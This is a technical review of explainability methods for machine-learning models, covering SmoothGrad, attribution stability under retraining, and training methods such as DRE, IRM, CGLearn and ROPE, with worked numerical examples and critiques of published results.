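Whether SmoothGrad's blurring is a defect depends on the size of the input change the reader cares about. Suppose retraining changes a model from x + 0.01 sin(100x) to x − 0.01 sin(100x). The two models' predictions never differ by more than 0.02, but the gradient at x = 0 drops from 2 to 0. SmoothGrad with a noise level of 0.1 gives about 1 for both models. If x increases from 0 to 0.5, both predictions rise by between 0.49 and 0.51, so SmoothGrad describes the effect of this change far better than either plain gradient. The plain gradient is right only for tiny changes, which an applicant would rarely make.

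Smoothing can also hide a real property of the model. The score for couples, min(1, total income/50), stops rising when their total income reaches 50 thousand dollars. For a couple earning 60 thousand, the plain gradient is correctly zero. If the noise in their total income has a standard deviation of 10 thousand, about 16% of the noisy copies fall below 50 thousand, so SmoothGrad gives income a positive slope. Retraining would probably produce the same result, so this misleading advice would be stable.

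Meyer and colleagues measured agreement rather than faithfulness, so we cannot tell from their experiments which of these cases is more common in real tables. Other results are mixed. Ley and colleagues cite earlier research that found SmoothGrad particularly faithful, but SmoothGrad often failed Murphy and Shrestha's directional test, which is poorly suited to gradients. A more useful check would compare the predicted and actual effects of realistic changes, both before and after retraining.

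### How good the advice is

Meyer and colleagues recommend the largest weight decay that does not reduce accuracy, softplus with the lowest possible β, and fine-tuning instead of retraining from scratch.

The evidence for more weight decay is reasonably good, even on the scores that don't depend on length. On WHO, it reduced accuracy only slightly: the retrained networks had a test accuracy of 92.5% with a weight decay of 0.01, compared with 93.7% at 0.001. It is essential that accuracy stays high, because an extreme weight decay would force all the weights to zero and give every model the same useless gradient.

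Softplus has the strongest support of the three, but the same condition applies. In the retraining experiments on WHO, the original network's test accuracy was 93.9% with ReLU and 91.5% with softplus at β = 5. After retraining on the full data, these were 93.7% and 92.6%. As β approaches zero, softplus, and therefore the network, becomes nearly linear over any fixed range of inputs. The network's gradient would then be almost the same at every row, making it easier to keep stable but leaving the model unable to learn curves or interactions.

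The evidence for fine-tuning is weak. At a weight decay of 0.001, fine-tuning changed the weights less than retraining did, by 1.53 compared with 3.50, but the corresponding gradient changes of 0.122 and 0.150 had overlapping ranges. At a weight decay of 0.01, fine-tuning changed the gradients more than retraining did, by 0.010 compared with 0.003. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of starting from the old weights, because the training schedules differed greatly. In the fine-tuning experiments on WHO, the original networks trained for 4,000 epochs, or passes through the data, and the new ones for 1,000 more, while each network in the retraining experiments trained for only 80. The paper reports no ranking or sign scores for the fine-tuned models.

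On HELOC with noise of 0.1, a higher learning rate, smaller batches and longer training of the original model also reduced agreement. The proposed explanation is that these choices give the two training runs more opportunity to diverge. This is plausible, but the old and new networks began with the same random weights, so they would have agreed perfectly with no training at all. Some of the agreement after short training may therefore come from these shared starting weights rather than from what the networks learned.

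The appendix reports mixed results for tree models on HELOC. Random forests generally had more stable LIME and SHAP attributions than single decision trees, as one would expect, since they average many trees. Shallower decision trees were more stable when the noise was small, but not reliably when it was large. Stronger regularisation made SHAP more stable for boosted trees and had no clear effect on LIME. Meyer and colleagues call these results preliminary.

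### How closely the tests resemble a real shift

Meyer and colleagues used the same initial weights for the original and retrained networks because earlier work had shown that attributions change with the random seed. This helps isolate the effect of the data, but it probably makes the agreement scores higher than they would be in ordinary practice, where a lender who retrains a model from scratch may well use a new seed. In experiments by Black and colleagues, top-five overlap on the warfarin data was 0.92 when the networks shared a seed and differed by one training row, but 0.67 when their seeds differed.

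Added noise is also a weak substitute for a new environment. If the columns are standardised and uncorrelated, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduces the coefficients of a linear regression by only about 1%. A correct attribution should hardly change, yet plain gradients on HELOC had a sign agreement of only 0.55. Correlated columns could explain some of this disagreement, because a little noise can greatly change how a model divides weight between two nearly identical columns. Agreement fell sharply only when the noise exceeded 0.1, so much of the disagreement at 0.1 probably comes from unstable training rather than the size of the shift.

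The WHO experiment uses a natural change over time, but it covers only one table and one cutoff year. Meyer and colleagues leave geographic shifts to future work. No direct replication with input gradients seems to have appeared by October 2026. The newer studies of SHAP and feature importances described above vary the seed or the sample, but not the population.

A stronger test would use two real environments, with several seeds in each and the same rows for every network. It would also need to measure prediction error, because some gradients should change. In the hospital example where the marker's relation to the disease reverses, the correct gradient moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, −0.5). A half-updated model with gradient (0.5, 0) would have a more stable attribution than the correct model, but its squared error in the new hospital would be 1.25 instead of 0.5.

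## Training a model to give consistent attributions

One response to unstable attributions is to change the training objective. Distributionally Robust Explanations (DRE), which Li and colleagues developed alongside their urban test, adds a penalty for gradients that are inconsistent between environments. It requires a label for the environment each row came from, but not expert judgments about which features are important.

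### How DRE works

Ideally, a row would have the same attribution whichever environment it came from. A loan applicant, for example, would have the same gradient in two cities. Nobody can train a model on this condition directly, because the data never show the same applicant in both cities. DRE uses pairs of different rows instead:

1. Take a row x from one environment and a row x′ with the same outcome from another.
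2. Compute the input gradients g(x) and g(x′).
3. Draw a weight τ between 0 and 1, and mix the rows into x̃ = τx + (1 − τ)x′.
4. Mix the two gradients with the same weight, and compare the result with the model's gradient at x̃.

Suppose the gradients are (0.4, −0.2) and (0.2, 0), and τ is 0.5. The mixed gradient is (0.3, −0.1). If the model's gradient at the midpoint is (0.5, −0.1), the sum of the absolute differences is 0.2, and training is meant to reduce this sum.

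The full objective is the average over pairs of

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · D[g(x̃), τg(x) + (1 − τ)g(x′)] + γ(‖g(x)‖₁ + ‖g(x′)‖₁).

Here ℓ is the ordinary prediction loss, D is a distance measure, and ‖g‖₁ is the L1 norm of the gradient (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). The default weights are λ = 1 and γ = 0.1. Li and colleagues added the L1 penalty because a model could otherwise satisfy the consistency term trivially, for example by spreading its attribution evenly over all features.

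The mixing weight τ follows a Beta distribution with both parameters equal to 0.2, which favours values near 0 and 1. About two thirds of the mixtures therefore give one row more than 90% of the weight. Because the objective contains gradients, each training step must also differentiate those gradients. On one image dataset, this raised the training time from 18.4 to 33.1 minutes.

The rule for forming pairs is unclear in regression. The paper's text pairs rows with the same true outcome, while its overview diagram pairs rows with the same prediction. Either rule is easy to apply to classes. But in the urban data, the outcome is a share of land, and the network returns 256 shares for each patch. Exact matches would be rare except among patches with no urban land, so the penalty would act mainly on those patches if exact matches were required. Li and colleagues give no rule for continuous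 outcomes. Anyone applying DRE to house prices or blood pressure would have to choose a tolerance, and a wide one would pair rows whose gradients may legitimately differ.

### Results on urban land

In the test that left out one world region at a time, DRE raised the average scientific consistency (the cosine similarity with the experts' importances) from −0.113 to 0.471. The average prediction residual fell from 9.70 × 10⁻⁴ to 7.91 × 10⁻⁴. The table gives the results for each left-out region, averaged over three training runs. "Consistency loss" is DRE's own penalty, computed on mixtures of rows from the left-out region and the training regions. It is scaled so that ERM's average is 1.

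| Left-out region | Cosine with experts, ERM | Cosine with experts, DRE | Consistency loss, ERM | Consistency loss, DRE | Change in residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 0.810 | 0.967 | 0.369 | 0.252 | −12% |
| East Asia | 0.779 | 0.779 | 0.225 | 0.211 | −21% |
| Europe | 0.100 | 0.760 | 0.998 | 0.092 | −20% |
| North Africa | −0.707 | 0.135 | 1.43 | 0.001 | −19% |
| North America | −0.653 | 0.189 | 2.14 | 0.000005 | −23% |
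| Oceania | 0.855 | 0.894 | 2.27 | 0.725 | +2% |
| Russia | −0.856 | 0.130 | 0.556 | 0.000005 | −21% |
| South America | −0.837 | 0.058 | 0.558 | 0.000006 | −17% |
| South Asia | −0.504 | 0.324 | 0.454 | 0.110 | −18% |
| Average | −0.113 | 0.471 | 1.00 | 0.155 | −18% |

(The paper prints ERM's consistency loss for North America as 21.4. It must be 2.14, because otherwise the row would not average 1.00.)

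The better predictions are the more convincing result, since the residual fell in eight of the nine regions. The gain is small in absolute terms. A residual of 0.01 means an error of one percentage point in the urban share of land, so the average error fell from about 0.10 to 0.08 percentage points. Li and colleagues used only ERM as a baseline on these data and report no spread across the three runs. It would help to know the error from predicting no change in urban land since 2000.

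The rise in scientific consistency is harder to interpret. Five regions had strongly negative scores under ERM and scores between 0.058 and 0.324 under DRE. If DRE had only erased the direction of the gradients in those five regions, so that each scored 0, the average would still have risen to 0.283. That rise would be about two thirds of the actual improvement. Europe shows the clearest real gain, from 0.100 to 0.760.

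The regional results only weakly support Li and colleagues' argument that robust explanations make the model generalise better. In East Asia, the score against the experts did not change, yet the residual fell by 21%. In Africa, the score rose to almost 1, but the residual fell by only 12%. Something other than better attributions probably explains at least part of the improvement in predictions.

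### Whether the gradients vanished

In North America, Russia and South America, DRE's consistency loss is near 0.000005, while the scores against the experts are only 0.06 to 0.19. One possible reason is that the gradients almost vanished. If every gradient became 100,000 times smaller, a consistency loss based on absolute differences would shrink by the same factor. The L1 penalty pushes training toward smaller gradients. Cosine similarity ignores magnitude, so it would not reveal the shrinkage, and the direction of such tiny gradients might mean little.

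Another possibility is that the network became nearly linear. It would then have almost no consistency loss, however large its gradients were, because they would be the same everywhere. The residuals in these three regions fell by about a fifth, so the models did not become useless. If the network predicts the change in urban share, as in the group's earlier paper, an almost constant output could still do well where few cells change. If it predicts the urban share in 2010, as the DRE paper says, it could hardly ignore the share in 2000. Average gradient lengths for the two methods would show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't report them.

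Li and colleagues provide indirect evidence from an ablation, in which they removed one part of the method at a time. They ran it only on photographs and used Grad-CAM instead of input gradients. Fidelity is the image measure described earlier, and higher is better.

| Training | Consistency loss | Fidelity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.000 | 0.758 | 74.6% |
| Consistency term only | 0.909 | 0.756 | 78.1% |
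| L1 penalty only | 0.364 | 0.698 | 71.2% |
| Both | 0.773 | 0.772 | 80.2% |

The L1 penalty alone gave by far the lowest consistency loss, although it does not compare environments at all. It also gave the worst fidelity and accuracy. A low consistency loss is therefore poor evidence of a good explanation. The consistency term reduced its own loss by only 9%, but it did raise accuracy. (The main results for the same images give the full method a loss of 0.229 against 1.120 for ERM, a much larger reduction than in the ablation. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

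Independent evidence is also limited to images. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained DRE and five other methods on one collection of photographs and tested them on others. DRE was more accurate than ERM in nine of twelve tests, with an average rank of 3.50 against 4.50. However, three of DRE's accuracies are each reported for two different tests, which suggests copying errors.

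### What the two penalties reward

The consistency term is weaker than the condition it replaces. The original condition requires a row's gradient to stay the same in another environment. The term requires only that the gradient change at a steady rate along the line between two rows. Every quadratic function meets this requirement exactly. If f(x) = c + w·x + ½xᵀAx, where A is a symmetric matrix, then g(x) = w + Ax and

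g(τx + (1 − τ)x′) = τ(w + Ax) + (1 − τ)(w + Ax′) = τg(x) + (1 − τ)g(x′).

For the model 0.5x₁ + 0.1x₂² and the pair of rows (2, 2) and (2, −2), the gradient for x₂ is 0.4 at the first row and −0.4 at the second. The consistency penalty is zero for every τ, even though the attributions have opposite signs.

With one feature, the mismatch is roughly ½τ(1 − τ)(x − x′)² times the third derivative of f. The loss term therefore discourages changes in curvature, especially between rows that are far apart. It is stricter for a ReLU network, whose gradient jumps between constant values. Its mismatch is zero for every τ only if the gradient is constant along the whole line between the two rows. Even then, the shared gradient may not reflect a relation that holds in new environments.

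In the earlier hospital example, the coefficient b linking the disease to the blood marker differs between hospitals. The linear model fitted at b = 1, with gradient (0.5, 0.5), and the invariant predictor, with gradient (1, 0), both satisfy the consistency term perfectly. Both gradients also have an L1 norm of 1, so neither penalty distinguishes the models. At b = 2, the fitted gradient is (0.2, 0.4), with an L1 norm of 0.6, so the L1 penalty favours the fitted, unstable model.

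Suppose a hospital group trains one linear model on equal numbers of patients from two hospitals, one with b = 1 and the other with b = 2. The group later uses the model in a third hospital, where b = −1.

| | Pooled regression | Invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0.4, 0.4) | (1, 0) |
| Average squared error in training | 0.4 | 1 |
| Consistency penalty | 0 | 0 |
| L1 norm | 0.8 | 1 |
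| Squared error in the third hospital | 3.12 | 1 |

DRE's objective is lower for the pooled regression than for the invariant predictor, because both its training error and its L1 norm are lower. The L1 comparison depends on the columns' units. If the group standardises both columns, the pooled regression's L1 norm rises to 1.38, above the invariant predictor's, which stays at 1. With the default weight of 0.1 on the gradient of each row in a pair, the objective is then 0.68 for the pooled regression and 1.2 for the invariant predictor, so minimising it still selects the pooled regression, which fails in the third hospital.

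The outcome enters DRE only through the ordinary loss and the choice of pairs. Neither penalty measures whether a feature's relation to the outcome is the same in every environment. If an unstable feature gives a smooth, accurate fit in the training environments, nothing in DRE's objective pushes the model to stop using it.

DRE can also penalise a correct model. When the training hospitals have b = 1 and b = −1, the best pooled predictor is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ · tanh(x₁x₂/2), whose average gradient for the marker rightly changes sign between them. With τ = 0.75, the earlier rows (2, 2) and (2, −2) mix to give (2, 1). The model's gradient for the marker at (2, 1) is 0.59, while the same mixture of the two rows' gradients is 0.28. Adding the small difference for the risk factor brings the penalty to 0.35. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about their own method, which uses DRE's mixing step.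 They suggest that when the causes of a label vary between environments, enforcing a stable attribution can bias a model towards features that do not transfer.

DRE may still improve predictions by making the network smoother, as weight decay and smooth activations do. That would fit the results for East Asia, where predictions improved but agreement with the experts did not. Comparing DRE with weight decay, or with the L1 penalty alone, on the urban data would test this explanation.

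### Penalising unstable relations

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, does use the outcome to compare environments. It looks for a representation of the features such that the same final layer is the best one in every environment. The practical version treats the whole network Φ as the representation and multiplies its output by a dummy weight w, fixed at 1. It minimises

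Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²],

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. The derivative in this penalty is not an input gradient. It measures whether multiplying all the predictions in one environment by a constant would reduce the loss there.

For the pooled regression with gradient (0.4, 0.4), the derivative is −0.48 in the hospital with b = 1 and 0.48 in the hospital with b = 2. Its predictions are too small in the first hospital and too large in the second. Both derivatives are zero for the invariant predictor. When λ is above about 2.6, the invariant predictor has a lower IRM objective than the pooled regression, despite its higher training error. IRM therefore detects an instability that DRE's consistency term does not.

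Training on two hospitals does not guarantee finding the invariant predictor, however. The model 0.5(x₂ − x₁) also has zero derivatives in both hospitals, because the best multiplier for x₂ − x₁ is 0.5 at both b = 1 and b = 2. Its average training error is 1, the same as the invariant predictor's. In the third hospital the best multiplier is −0.5, and the model's squared error is 6.5, about twice that of the pooled regression. Adding the third hospital to the training data would rule this model out.

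*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves more general results for classification. It assumes that some hidden features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while for others this relation varies. Even with unlimited data and observations that are a linear function of these features, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor only if there are more training environments than varying features, so ten varying features require at least eleven environments. Otherwise, there is a predictor that uses only the varying features and has a lower training loss than the invariant one.

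Rosenfeld and colleagues' result for non-linear models is more troubling. They prove that some predictor nearly minimises IRM's penalised objective and behaves almost exactly like the invariant predictor on the training data. In a sufficiently different environment, however, it matches the ERM solution on nearly all rows. If the relation between the varying features and the label reverses in that environment, the predictor's accuracy is almost zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a predictor, but a low penalty in the training environments cannot rule it out. They extend their results to several related methods.

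IRM's penalty also does little to constrain individual attributions in a flexible network. It applies to one derivative per environment, while a table with 20 columns has 20 input-gradient entries for every row.

### Comparing the gradients used in training

*CGLearn* (Chowdhury and Terejanu, 2024) compares gradients between environments feature by feature. This resembles DRE, but the gradients are of the loss with respect to the model's weights, not of the output with respect to its inputs. They show how each environment's data would change a feature's weight in the next training step.

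For a linear model, CGLearn computes the mean and standard deviation of a feature's loss gradient across environments. It updates the feature's weight only if the absolute mean divided by the standard deviation reaches a chosen threshold. In the two training hospitals, starting from weights of zero, the loss gradient for the risk factor is −2 in both, so the ratio is infinite. For the marker it is −4 and −8, which gives a ratio of 6/2 = 3. A threshold of 4 keeps the marker's weight at zero throughout training, and the model ends at the invariant solution (1, 0). A threshold of 1 allows the marker's weight to change. Chowdhury and Terejanu choose the threshold using validation data.

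The version for neural networks applies the test to the length of each feature's gradient in the first layer, which discards the gradient's direction. Suppose a feature has a single first-layer weight, with loss gradients of 3 in one environment and −2 in another. The linear test gives 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 and would normally block the update. The lengths are 3 and 2, which give 2.5/0.5 = 5, so the feature may pass even though the two gradients would move its weight in opposite directions.

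A blocked feature can still appear in the attributions. CGLearn leaves the feature's first-layer weights at their initial values, which are normally random, and the later layers continue to train with those weights in place. The feature's input gradient can therefore remain well above zero.

Chowdhury and Terejanu tested ERM, IRM and CGLearn on four small tabular datasets. The first two rows below show root-mean-square error in environments left out of training (lower is better), and the other two show accuracy (higher is better).

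| Data | ERM | IRM | CGLearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 6.43 | 6.99 | 5.49 |
| Yacht resistance | 3.47 | 4.36 | 2.29 |
| Red wine quality | 58.1% | 58.7% | 59.6% |
| White wine quality | 51.2% | 51.6% | 52.3% |

IRM did worse than ERM on both regression datasets and only slightly better on the wine data. This is weak evidence against IRM, because Chowdhury and Terejanu created artificial environments by clustering similar rows. If the clusters depended only on the features, the experiment mainly tested prediction on unfamiliar rows, and there may have been few unstable relations for IRM to remove.

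CGLearn's advantage on house prices may come partly from differences in how well the CGLearn and ERM models trained. CGLearn's error on the training environments was 1.91, compared with 3.57 for ERM, and a method that only blocks some of ERM's updates should not normally fit the training data so much better. The paper does not measure attributions.

CGLearn relies on agreement between training environments, so it fails when an unreliable feature looks reliable in all of them. On images of coloured digits, colour predicted the label in both training environments, so CGLearn kept it, but the relationship was reversed in the test. CGLearn's test accuracy was 29.1%, compared with 17.1% for ERM and 66.9% for IRM.

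### Marking features as irrelevant

Experts sometimes know that a feature is unreliable when the data do not show it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez proposed a way to use such knowledge in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). As Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, restate it, the objective for each row is

ℓ(f(x), y) + λ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x)‖² + β‖θ‖².

The mask m is 1 for each irrelevant feature and 0 for each relevant one, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The second term therefore penalises the input gradient only for irrelevant features. The last term is weight decay on the model's weights θ.

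In the two training hospitals, a doctor could mark the blood marker as unreliable. Without weight decay, a penalty with λ = 10 changes the pooled regression's gradient from (0.4, 0.4) to (0.84, 0.11), and λ = 100 changes it to (0.98, 0.01). The penalty works here and DRE does not because the doctor supplies information that is missing from the two hospitals' data.

If a column in a table is unreliable for every row, deleting it is often simpler than applying the penalty, and it removes the model's dependence on that column completely. The penalty is more useful when a column matters for some rows but not others. For example, a toxicologist could use it to make a model ignore epoxides in steroids but not in other compounds.

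A zero gradient at the training rows does not guarantee that the model ignores the column. A network can be flat at 0 and at 1 in a home-ownership column and still rise steeply in between, so switching the value changes the prediction. Ghitu and colleagues address this by penalising the largest masked gradient found anywhere within a chosen distance of the row, moving only the irrelevant features:

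ℓ(f(x), y) + λ · max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖.

Finding the exact maximum is impractical for large networks. One version of the method samples random changes, another uses gradient steps to search for a bad change, and a third computes an upper bound. For the home-ownership column, ε would have to be large enough to cover the range from 0 to 1.

The six datasets contain images or text, so the results don't show how well either penalty works on tabular data. On one synthetic set of digit images, accuracy in the worst-performing group was 22% with ERM, 85% with the original penalty and 95% with the upper-bound version.

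Correlated columns limit what both penalties can do. Suppose a bank masks age but keeps years of employment. The model can use years of employment as a substitute for age, so its predictions still vary with age while the gradient for age is close to zero everywhere. The attribution would be stable and faithful to the model, but a regulator would be wrong to read it as evidence that age had no influence on lending.

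### Making the explanation robust

Robust Post hoc Explanations (ROPE), from *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020), changes the explanation rather than the model. The explanations are simple models, such as logistic regressions, fitted to imitate a complex one. Such an imitation can match the complex model on the original data and fail elsewhere. For example, a lender's model might use only income from tax records, while the imitation uses only income from the application form. If the two columns always agree in the original data, the imitation matches the lender's model perfectly there but fails on data where they differ.

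ROPE fits the explanation E to the model B by minimising the average over rows of

max over δ in Δ of ℓ(E(x + δ), B(x + δ)).

The set Δ contains small changes δ to the features, limited both per feature and in total. In each training step, ROPE searches for the change in Δ that makes the explanation worst, then improves the explanation for that change. Changing one income column without the other would expose an explanation that imitates the model incorrectly.

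For models with a numerical output, if the average worst-case error is at most ε, the explanation predicts the effect of changing any one feature by a permitted amount to within 2ε on average. This guarantee is a form of faithfulness for changes of a realistic size, instead of the infinitesimal changes that define a gradient.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested ROPE on a five-layer neural network, using data on defendants on bail in two states, students in two school districts and patients in two counties. They fitted each explanation to one group and measured its fidelity, here the share of rows on which the explanation and the network gave the same label. Each table cell gives the fidelity in the original group, then in the other group.

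| Explanation | Bail | Students | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79; 0.64 | 0.68; 0.57 | 0.81; 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76; 0.66 | 0.67; 0.59 | 0.83; 0.68 |
| ROPE, one logistic regression | 0.61; 0.59 | 0.57; 0.57 | 0.70; 0.68 |
| ROPE, several logistic regressions | 0.79; 0.74 | 0.70; 0.69 | 0.82; 0.76 |
| ROPE, several sets of rules | 0.82; 0.77 | 0.73; 0.71 | 0.84; 0.78 |

Lakkaraju and colleagues treat a smaller percentage drop in fidelity as greater robustness. By that standard the single logistic regression is the most robust of these explanations, but only because its fidelity was low to begin with. Its fidelity in the second group was no higher than LIME's on any of the three tables. The versions with several local models do improve on LIME and SHAP, since their fidelity was higher in the second group and at least about as high in the first.

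In another test, they trained a logistic regression on one group of defendants, fitted explanations to it using the other group, and compared the explanations' coefficients with the model's. The distance from the true coefficients was 2.69 for ROPE with one logistic regression, 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME. The input gradient of the log-odds would have given a distance of zero, because it equals the coefficients at every row. ROPE's advantage is therefore over other explanations fitted to data, which depend on the rows used for fitting. ROPE could still help someone who needs a short summary of a non-linear model or has no access to the model's derivatives. If the model relies on a relation that holds in only one state, a good ROPE explanation will reveal that reliance but not remove it.
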